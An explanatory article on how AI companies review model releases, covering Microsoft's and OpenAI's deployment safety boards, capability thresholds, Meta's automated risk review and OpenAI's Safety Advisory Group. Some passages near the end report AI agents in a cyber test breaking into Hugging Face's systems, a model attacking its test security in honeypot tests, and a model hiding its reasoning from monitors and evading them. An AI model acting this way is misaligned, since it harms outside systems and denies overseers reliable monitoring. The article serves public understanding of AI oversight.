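# Deployment safety boards and digital safety boards: how companies review AI releases internally

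## What a deployment safety board is

A deployment safety board is a group that reviews an artificial intelligence (AI) model or product before its release and either decides whether to release it or advises the person who decides. The review comes late, after engineers have finished training the model, the program that will answer questions or carry out tasks, and the company has set a launch date. The board or the person it advises must then approve the release, reject it, or set conditions for approval.

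Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether an AI model is safe enough to release. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Federation of American Scientists observed in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* that leading laboratories were largely free to make this judgment. Governments have acted since then, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) points to the European Union's AI Act, now entering enforcement, and to new laws in US states. But the people who examine a model closely in the weeks before launch still usually work for the company that wants to launch it.

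*Review body* is the general term for any internal group, whatever its name, that examines an AI model or product for risk and advises or decides on its release. A *deployment safety board* (DSB) is a review body whose main task is the release decision. When capitalized, "Deployment Safety Board" refers to the one that Microsoft and OpenAI set up together.

A *trigger* is the written condition that makes a review compulsory, such as a model passing a capability threshold or a customer wanting to use it for something sensitive. *Residual risk* is what remains after safeguards such as content filters have removed part of the risk, and the decision-maker accepts or refuses it. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company, where staff may already be writing code with it. This can begin well before the public sees the model, so a review held only at launch comes too late to cover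 it.

### Neighbouring bodies

Much of the confusion about deployment safety boards comes from the word "board". A company's board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing the whole company and can replace the chief executive. A deployment safety board reviews particular models and products, and has neither that legal duty nor that power.

OpenAI has both levels. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of staff. About a year after ChatGPT's launch, the reporter Anna Tong described it as a new advisory group that would review safety reports and send them to executives and directors. The executives would decide, and the directors could reverse their decisions. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is made up of directors and can delay a release. Zico Kolter chairs it, and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would join it, according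 to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

A deployment safety board also differs from an outside advisory council, whose members come from universities, campaign groups or other firms. Council members see what the company chooses to show them, and the company can often act without consulting them. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an AI ethics board like this. Nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Some outside bodies do have power over company decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about what people post on Facebook and Instagram, but it has no say over whether Meta may launch a new model.

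A deployment safety board resembles a research ethics committee but is responsible for a wider group of people. An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), examines a proposed study on human subjects before it starts and protects the people who take part. A deployment safety board has to consider everyone who might use a product and anyone those users might harm, almost none of whom will have signed a consent form. The two roles can overlap, because a company that tries out an unfinished chatbot on a few thousand customers is doing something quite like an experiment on people, even if it doesn't call it one.

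A separate team runs the tests. In a submission to the UK government, Microsoft (2023) described its AI Red Team, formed in 2018, as specialists who think like attackers and probe AI systems for failures. Their job is to produce evidence. If they find that a model gives dangerous instructions in two attempts out of a hundred, somebody with authority still has to decide whether that is too many. That person has to weigh how bad the instructions are, what else would stop a user from acting on them, and how much the company stands to gain from the launch. In practice, testing and deciding are less clearly separated. Microsoft wrote that a review by the joint DSB included "model capability discovery", meaning work to find out what a model can do, which sounds much like testing.

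### Where the form came from

The oldest forerunner of the deployment safety board is ethics review of research on people. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 required review boards at institutions that sought federal health funding for such research. Fortune (2022) cited these boards in health care and biotechnology as a precedent for the AI review boards that companies had started to create. Companies adopted the practice of reviewing before anyone faces the risk, but without the legal requirement, and a company that sets up its own review body can generally rewrite its rules or close it.

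The AI industry's first attempts at internal oversight focused more on principles than on releases. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist messages less than 16 hours after going online, according to Fortune. Microsoft drafted its first AI principles that same year and formally adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The job of its Aether committee (short for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) was to advise the company's leaders on the opportunities and problems that AI raised.

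Google set up an outside council in 2019, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The appointments of a right-wing think tank's president and a drone company's chief executive met heavy opposition, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it, too soon to tell whether it could have influenced anything.

By 2022 the idea had spread well beyond AI developers. Fortune listed the drug maker Merck and the telecoms company Orange among the firms with such boards, along with Facebook, Microsoft and Google. It also cited a Brookings survey in which around 66% of respondents thought every company should have one.

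Advice on principles such as fairness or reliability is not enough to determine whether a particular model can be released on a given date. That requires a body that is part of the release process. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a model's development or deployment should proceed and on what terms. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint body across the two companies.

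### The joint Microsoft-OpenAI board

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and Microsoft put those models into its own products and offered them to customers. The same model could therefore reach the public through either company, and problems with either release would affect both, so it made sense for them to approve releases jointly.

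The fullest public description of that gate is Microsoft's submission to the UK government, dated 26 October 2023 and prepared for that autumn's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the DSB's processes in 2021 because they expected to need "a comprehensive pre-release review process focused on AI safety and alignment". (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.) They had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review, which took place before a model's first release or before its "downstream deployment", meaning its later use in other products or services. Staff prepared files for the DSB on how the companies had identified, measured and managed the risks. By then the DSB had reviewed several frontier models, the most capable of their day, though Microsoft named only GPT-4 in that passage.

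The year 2021 refers only to the processes. Microsoft did not say when the DSB first met or which model it reviewed first. Microsoft also wrote this account for a government that had asked about its safety policies, so it likely presents the company favorably.

In its description of the DSB, Microsoft did not name the members or say how many seats there were or how they were divided between the two companies. It did not explain what would happen if one company wanted to release a model and the other did not. It wrote of "review" without saying whether the DSB could stop a launch. Neither company appears to have published a list of members since.

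After the DSB cleared the model, Microsoft ran a separate safety review of the model as part of a product. For Bing Chat, the search assistant that ran partly on GPT-4, Microsoft limited the number of exchanges in a session to keep conversations from drifting, and linked answers to their sources so that users would not trust unsupported claims too readily. These safeguards were part of the product, so a review of the model alone could not have shown whether they worked. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chaired the Responsible AI Council, a higher body that took up the hard questions for the whole company.

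In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. According to *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, from Particle.news, she said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the DSB's review. Her account is one side of a dispute, but it suggests that the DSB mattered in practice and did not exist only in a government submission, since at least one senior executive cared whether a model had to go through it.

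It is not publicly known whether the DSB still exists. Neither company appears to have announced its end or confirmed that it survived their later agreements, which changed the partnership a great deal. Fortune (2025) reported that the earlier deal barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) on its own and from training models above a certain amount of computation. In November 2025, as those limits ended, Mustafa Suleyman, who had joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI unit, announced a "superintelligence" team. By 2026 Microsoft was listing its own general-purpose models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, and describing its own central process for reviewing releases.

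The 2021 arrangement suited a partnership in which OpenAI built the frontier models and Microsoft distributed them. It is harder to see why Microsoft would take its own models to a joint board with OpenAI, or why OpenAI would want a competitor reading its risk files. Perhaps the DSB has lapsed, or now covers only the models that Microsoft still takes from OpenAI. This is a guess based on the companies' incentives, and no document confirms it.

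### Digital safety, and how a remit grows

*Digital safety* means protecting people from harmful or illegal content and conduct in digital products. It covers abuse, fraud, self-harm and risks to children. Many of these problems are older than chatbots, and products without AI can also cause them.

A *digital safety board* is a review body that covers digital safety throughout a product's life, not only when deciding whether to release it. The term is a description rather than an established title. No AI company appears to have published a charter for a body of that name or to have given that name to an existing deployment safety board. The two terms share initials, but in connection with Microsoft and OpenAI, "DSB" means the deployment safety board.

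The wider remit exists, although the title does not, and a company can adopt it in two ways. One is to extend review to more stages of a model's development and use. Microsoft presented the joint DSB in 2023 as a check before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats release as one stage among several. It starts with research, where OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), then covers testing and close monitoring during internal deployment, safeguards for external deployment, and the handling and disclosure of incidents.

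Microsoft has been moving the same way. One reason, according to its *Responsible AI in 2026*, is that it increasingly builds agents, AI systems that take actions with tools and data. Their risks can change as they interact with users and other systems. An agent that keeps a memory of its work may behave differently three months after launch, and a review before launch can't examine what happens in those months.

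The other route is to add kinds of harm. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers capabilities that threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and the company sends other risks to its broader governance programme. Emotional dependence, such as a teenager relying on a chatbot for company, falls outside the framework, and a review that looked only for large-scale dangers could clear the product without anyone raising the issue. Microsoft now has a Sensitive Interactions Policy for such cases. It requires techniques to keep the system from behaving too much like a person, limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and stronger safeguards for young people.

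A company can take one route without the other. OpenAI's November 2026 account covers a model's whole life but focuses on misuse and misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend). Another company might check a product carefully for fraud and child safety before launch and not review it afterwards. Microsoft has done some of both, but it spreads the work over several policies and teams, so no single group there could be called its digital safety board.

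The number of reviews may be part of the reason. By October 2023 the joint DSB had reviewed "several" models. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and supported more than 450 further reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses. A committee of senior people cannot review every one of those. A review body with a wider remit depends more on the rules that determine which cases reach it, and on the staff who clear the rest.

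## Which products and changes must be reviewed

A company can require a review based on what a model can do, what people will use it for, or what has changed since the last review. Microsoft uses all three criteria in some form. Each criterion misses some products, but those products may still meet another.

### Capability thresholds

Microsoft's 2023 account of the joint DSB did not include the capability thresholds that triggered a review, so outsiders can't tell which models should have had one. The arrangement was also slightly circular, because the review included finding out what a model could do, but someone had to know this roughly before deciding that the model needed a review.

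Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, updated in February 2026, sets out two rounds of testing. In the first, called a leading indicator assessment, staff run the model through benchmarks (standard tests) of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, advanced software engineering and planning with tools. Microsoft typically includes a benchmark only if the best models score below 70% on it, because a test that every strong model passes can't show which one has pulled ahead. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out dangerous abilities, for instance by connecting the model to tools or by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose).

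The first round is compulsory for any model that falls under frontier-model laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It is also compulsory when Microsoft fine-tunes its own or another company's model with more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation another company used, it sets the limit at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Staff repeat the tests during the model's main training, after it, after the later training that shapes its behaviour, and before deployment. They test again at least every six months, since new tools and further fine-tuning can make an old model more capable.

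The deeper assessment gives each dangerous capability a rating of low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft can release a model with low or medium ratings under its ordinary rules, but a high or critical rating requires further review and more safeguards. For autonomy, "low" covers basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person less than an hour. "Medium" covers a few hours' work, with a human stepping in when something complicated goes wrong. A model is rated "high" if it can do several days' worth of general work alone, or the vast majority of coding at an expert's level. "Critical" means fully automating AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human researchers.

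The thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on judgment. A model rates as medium if it gives "some assistance" to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat, and as high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general scientific education working on the same threat. Microsoft puts no number on either phrase and argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is young. That is reasonable, but it means two careful assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model needs further review.

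In its February 2026 update, Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control (a model's ability to undermine people's efforts to direct it or shut it down) to the framework, but set no thresholds for either. The company is still researching how to evaluate both before deployment. Until it finishes, a model could be very good at manipulating people without reaching a threshold that requires further review under the framework.

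The first round also has a weakness. It uses general benchmarks as a proxy for danger, and a specialised model might do poorly on most of them while knowing a great deal about one hazardous subject. Microsoft intends to move towards testing directly for dangerous capabilities as evaluations improve.

### Kinds of use

For many products, capability is a poor guide to harm. A mediocre model that decides which patients see a doctor first can do more damage than a brilliant one that corrects spelling. Microsoft therefore has a separate trigger for what it calls Sensitive Uses. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the Office of Responsible AI gets involved when a product's foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

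- A consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare services.
- Significant physical or psychological injury. The example is a system that gives safety alerts in an industrial workplace.
- A restriction of someone's human rights. Here the example is computer vision in public spaces, which could limit people's right to assemble.

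The product in the workplace example is meant to prevent injuries, but it still needs a review because workers may rely on it and it may fail to alert them.

Microsoft also has a category of restricted uses. When the company wants to deploy another firm's AI application, staff check whether the planned use is sensitive or restricted. A sensitive use goes to review, and a restricted one cannot go ahead.

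The rule covers only "foreseeable" misuse, so someone has to imagine the misuse before the rule can apply. The product team knows the product best, but it may overlook misuse because it has spent months thinking about how the product will help people.

Microsoft seems to read its criteria broadly. Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars in a customer's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft gave it a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities, although none of the three criteria mentions agents. This is probably because Microsoft now takes anything powerful and unfamiliar to its Sensitive Uses team, though one could argue that the agent meets the criteria because sending the wrong email might lead to somebody losing a job.

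The wider programme's current name, Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies, fits that reading. The Emerging Technologies part, which the Office of Responsible AI launched in 2025, examines new capabilities before the company has a formal policy on them. Its two published examples are memory, which lets an assistant keep information about a user between conversations, and agents that operate a computer. Staff give early guidance to the teams building these capabilities, and that guidance can later become a requirement in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for all its AI products. Microsoft does not say that teams must wait for this guidance before launching, so the Emerging Technologies part is better understood as a way to develop future review triggers than as a trigger itself.

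### Kinds of change

The simplest rule is that anything new needs a review, whether a new model, a new feature or an existing product in a new market. Under this rule, nobody has to predict whether a change is dangerous to decide whether it needs a review.

In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, imposed such a rule on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as part of a privacy order. According to the Center for Digital Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, Meta must check any "new or modified" product, service or practice that handles consumers' data for privacy and security risks. Meta's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) lists a dedicated Privacy Review function among the teams the company built as it overhauled its privacy programme under the order.

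The words "or modified" make the rule hard to evade, but also laborious to follow for a company that constantly changes its apps. Microsoft uses a looser test for frontier models. After a model's first deeper assessment, Microsoft repeats the assessment if there are "material changes" to the deployed model's risk profile. Its examples are letting people fine-tune the model, and significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability. Staff have to judge whether any other change is material before the review that would help them find out.

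A model can also go through several reviews before it reaches the public. Microsoft released its image generator MAI-Image-2 to developers through Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, and to consumers through Bing Image Creator. Microsoft says assessment teams reviewed test results and safeguards at every release checkpoint. Repeated review makes sense because the two routes have different users and filters.

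New markets get less attention. Microsoft's description of its release reviews does not list entry into another country as a trigger. The company accepts that many risks depend on local laws and norms, and it is funding research on how to evaluate AI across languages and cultures. A safety filter that works well in English may miss threats or slang in Swahili, even if the product is otherwise identical.

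### Microsoft's intake and its load

At Microsoft, an employee starts by answering what the company calls "a small set of fact-based questions" about the planned release. Software then applies the company's rules for categorising risk and directs the employee to the requirements for that kind of release. Experts from several teams advise on the cases that employees submit.

Microsoft's report does not list the questions, but making them factual is sensible. If an engineer has to say whether a feature is risky, the answer will depend on how worried the engineer is and how close the deadline is. Somebody else can check the answer to a factual question, such as whether the feature can send messages without the user's approval. Microsoft says the method helps non-specialist staff and keeps the requirements in proportion to the launch.

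The requirements come in two types. Core requirements apply to every product at a given level (model, developer platform or finished application). Scenario requirements are added for particular cases, such as agents or frontier models. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses requires additional assessment.

A wrong answer at this stage can lead to a less thorough review than the product needs, and the people who handle it later may follow the procedure correctly without noticing the mistake. Microsoft says it has added quality control to check that assessments fit the release, but it does not describe those checks or report how often they find a mistake.

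Microsoft relies on routing because of the volume of work. It reports nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, or about 48 a week, and more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews, or about nine a week. It does not say whether the two counts overlap, so the number of distinct cases could be anywhere from about 2,500 to about 2,950.

If a committee spent one hour on each generative AI case, it would need to sit for 48 hours a week. Many reviews must therefore consist largely of checking that a team has met a standard list of requirements, which may be adequate for a new button that summarises an email. Microsoft doesn't say how many people work on the reviews or how long one takes, so outsiders can't calculate the average depth of a review. An average would also hide large differences between reviews. For example, more than 250 clinicians helped Microsoft evaluate Copilot Health,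 which answers health questions using people's medical records, before its release.

The Sensitive Uses team handles nine cases a week, which leaves more room for discussion, but the number has grown quickly. The team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019. Nearly a quarter of them came in the latest year, almost double the earlier average of roughly 240 a year. More than 30% of the latest cases concerned agents or similar autonomous features, which is at least 135 cases, or two to three a week. These are probably among the slowest to review, because an agent can go wrong through a long chain of actions as well as through a single bad answer. Microsoft also reports in its summary that agents made up 30% of the generative AI releases it assessed, which would be about 750 releases.

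### Automated review at Meta

Meta has gone further, with plans to automate much of the review itself. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, used internal documents to report for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, product teams had needed approval from human risk assessors before sending an update to billions of users.

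Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements and launches. People still review some projects, including those with new risks, but Allyn and Bond reported that the product team decides whether to request a human review. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews of sensitive subjects such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

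Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a stronger rebuttal in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals: "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and a system applies them so that nobody has to remember to. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

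The two accounts are closer than they sound. If people write a rule and software applies it to a product that no person examines, Meta can say that humans made the decision and its critics can say that a machine did. The accounts differ more importantly on who notices that a case doesn't fit the rules. Sherman said that issues flagged by the automated review, including any the rules don't address, go to a human. In NPR's account, the product team decides whether a case falls outside the rules.

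Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that this worried him because most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and the company doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, adds that a proper assessment has to consider a product's social setting and the unexpected ways people might use it, which technical details alone won't reveal. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it.

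In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation because technology could now handle routine processes, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported that the cuts affected more than 100 people.

By March 2026 Meta had turned its privacy review into a broader Risk Review programme that also covers safety and security. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that AI does the first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel, high-impact problems. The AI fills in documents, scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

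This could well improve some reviews. A system that reads every proposal may find a missing safeguard that a tired reviewer would overlook, and the safeguard is easier to add before the code is finished. But Protti gave no error rates and did not say how many automated decisions the experts had overturned, so outsiders have only the company's word for his claim of "dramatically better outcomes."

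He did say that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Even 20,000 would be about 385 a week, eight times Microsoft's rate for generative AI, although Meta's figure covers far more than AI products. If Meta automated 90% of those, people would still have around 38 a week to examine closely, which is manageable provided that those are the reviews that most need human attention.

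The FTC's order obliges Meta to review changes that it might otherwise let through, but the order's terms may change. In April 2026, the US government asked a federal court to reject Meta's attempt to stop the FTC from reopening the 2020 case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

Meta kept at least part of the old arrangement in the European Union. According to an internal announcement seen by NPR, its headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data there. The same feature could therefore go through a different review depending on where its users live.

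### Five releases and how they could escape

Suppose a company with a popular chatbot copies Microsoft's triggers for capability and sensitive use, and also requires a review of every new model or feature. It is planning five releases.

| Release | Capability threshold | Kind of use | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Tests required if frontier-model laws apply | Review if a sensitive use is foreseeable | Review |
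| Faster variant of that model | Perhaps no tests until the six-month repeat | No new use | Depends on whether it counts as new |
| Memory feature | Same model, so no immediate tests | Depends on whether staff foresee harm | Review |
| Trial in one country | Same model, so no immediate tests | Review if the product is sensitive | Depends on whether a trial counts as a release |
| Customised version for a hospital | Fine-tuning usually too small | Review if it affects patients' care | Review if staff treat it as a new product |

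A new base model is the hardest release to miss, because its launch is a major event and testing begins while it is still in training. It could still avoid the deeper assessment if it is dangerous in a narrow subject that general benchmarks measure badly. Employees may also have been using it for months before launch, which is a reason for internal use to trigger a review too.

A faster variant of a model is more likely to escape review. Engineers might make the model smaller, or train it briefly to give shorter answers, using far less than a third of the original computation. They will be inclined to call it the same model, since customers are meant to notice only the speed. But compressing a model can weaken its training to refuse dangerous requests, and a cheaper model lets a fraudster send more messages for the same money. The dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the DSB's approval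 concerned this sort of release. A rule that covered any "modified" model would require review of these variants, but also of many harmless changes.

Adding memory changes a product a great deal, even though the model's benchmark scores may stay the same. The product can now bring up a user's divorce three weeks after they mentioned it, and an attacker may be able to plant a false memory that affects later answers. The rule about new features should lead to a review, but the review will be shallow if the questionnaire was written before the company built memory and has no question about it. Microsoft intends its Emerging Technologies programme to address this problem, and its Sensitive Interactions Policy now covers memory across sessions.

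A trial in one country can escape review because the team calls it an experiment rather than a release. The team may argue that the trial will gather evidence for the review, which is fair. Microsoft, for example, first offered Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States so that it could learn from their feedback. But if the company reviews only the worldwide launch, people in the trial face the product's risks without the protection of a review. By the time of that launch, the product will also appear to have worked well, but only in one language and under one set of laws. It is safer to count the first use by anyone outside the company as a release, and to review the product again before the trial expands.

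The hospital version should go to a Sensitive Uses review if the hospital plans to use it to decide which patients to treat first. Nearly 30% of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses cases in the latest year were custom products for customers, and nearly 21% of those, or around 28 cases, were in healthcare and life sciences. If the hospital asks only for a tool to summarise doctors' notes, a reviewer might reasonably decide that this is routine. But six months later, a busy ward could start using the summaries to rank its waiting list, and nobody at the company would fill in a new form because the software hadn't changed.

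## What the reviewers see and how they decide

Once a trigger applies, someone gathers the evidence into a file, and someone else reads it and decides what to recommend. OpenAI has described this stage in detail, and its model Astra went through much of it publicly in August and September 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI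 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI still judged Astra against the same Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### The file

Staff first write a Capabilities Report, which starts with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance what score on these tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better technique. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the report and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study.

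Astra's results show why an automated score may not be enough to judge a model's risk. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that test too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it attacked a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

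A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers what the company will do about the danger. Staff list the ways severe harm could happen, match each one to safeguards, and give evidence of how well those safeguards work. On malicious users, they can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors will catch people who get past the refusals, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

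The evidence reviewers see includes red-team results. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed nearly 60% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and other safeguards back up the refusals. But the risk from repeated attempts helps explain why OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a tougher test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

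The model might also cause harm without a malicious user. Earlier in 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then designed "honeypot" tests, which gave a model very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the security in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card to warn that observing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable, partly because it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

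The Safeguards Report must also assess the residual risk and describe any notable limitations in the evidence. OpenAI's documents set different thresholds for severe risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets laws in California and the European Union. This framework counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far below the "thousands" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning, which is useful because later reviewers can check it.

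Reviewers can also consider rival products. If another company already offers an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, one more release may add little risk. But every company can say this about the others. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards for this reason only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release, publicly announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

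Finally, reviewers need to know how the company will notice a failure after launch. For Astra, OpenAI planned to run classifiers (programs that sort activity into categories) on the model's written reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and to stop anything that looked unauthorised. But OpenAI's tests had found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning revealed, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Whoever approved the release therefore accepted a monitoring plan that relied partly on written reasoning, even though that reasoning was becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI also found, however, that Astra was less likely to break the rules.

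The internal file may contain much more than the public system card, but reviewers still work with early numbers, which can be wrong. According to the card's change log, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September, nearly three weeks after launch, because it had set up the test incorrectly. Any of those scores that reviewers saw before the release would have been wrong.

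### Who prepares the file and who reads it

For years, a specialist Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks at OpenAI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had divided this work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The reporting line matters more than the team's name, because a specialist whose manager is also responsible for a launch may find it harder to insist on an unfavorable assessment.

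The framework defines the company's leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the SAG's members to renewable one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI did not name the members in the framework, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out in 2025. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the group includes a biologist, or how many members also work on the products they review.

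OpenAI wants the group to offer a "diversity of perspectives", but it doesn't reserve a seat for anyone from outside the company, or for anyone who would represent users or the people they might harm. The SAG can choose to ask independent experts for an opinion. Its remit probably affects its membership too, and people chosen for their judgment about bioweapons may have little insight into whether a chatbot is worsening a teenager's loneliness.

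### What the SAG can recommend

After reading both reports, the SAG can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. Otherwise, it can ask for more evidence that they work, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions for the release.

The recommendation then goes to the leadership, which makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk, although the directors can reverse that decision. OpenAI also states that the leadership can decide without the SAG's participation to prevent a "filibuster", so a slow or divided SAG can't hold up a launch by failing to reach a view.

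The SAG's list of possible recommendations doesn't include outright refusal, though the group could recommend conditions the company can't meet. OpenAI also says the group will try to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is sensible for a business with frequent releases, but a member who wants to stop a launch then has to argue against smaller remedies as well as the launch itself.

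There is some protection against a chief executive who ignores the SAG, though it is much weaker than a veto. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so overruling it would at least leave a record. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

### The same step at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

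OpenAI's two reports parallel ones that Anthropic had already introduced. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, staff compiled a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. Executives therefore had the last word, as at OpenAI, but they had a firmer rule to apply. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level.

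Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, puts more weight on documents that outsiders can examine. It sets rules for publishing Risk Reports, choosing external reviewers and deciding what those reviewers can see. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an external review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. At OpenAI, the SAG decides whether to seek an independent opinion. Anthropic's arrangement is safer in this respect because a review group that is confident in its own judgment is unlikely to ask for an outside opinion.

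Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is more like the SAG because it also makes recommendations, though these cover development as well as release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three companies among the twelve that have published policies on severe risks.

### Five outcomes

The simplest outcome is approval, which is probably also the most common because OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards and need few new ones. The next simplest is approval with conditions. For example, OpenAI treated its three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology and released them with safeguards adapted to each model.

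A company can also limit the rollout. At the US government's request, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners a preview of GPT-5.6 before releasing it broadly. A limited rollout reduces the number of people who can misuse a model and gives the company time to learn, but trusted partners are unlikely to behave like the public.

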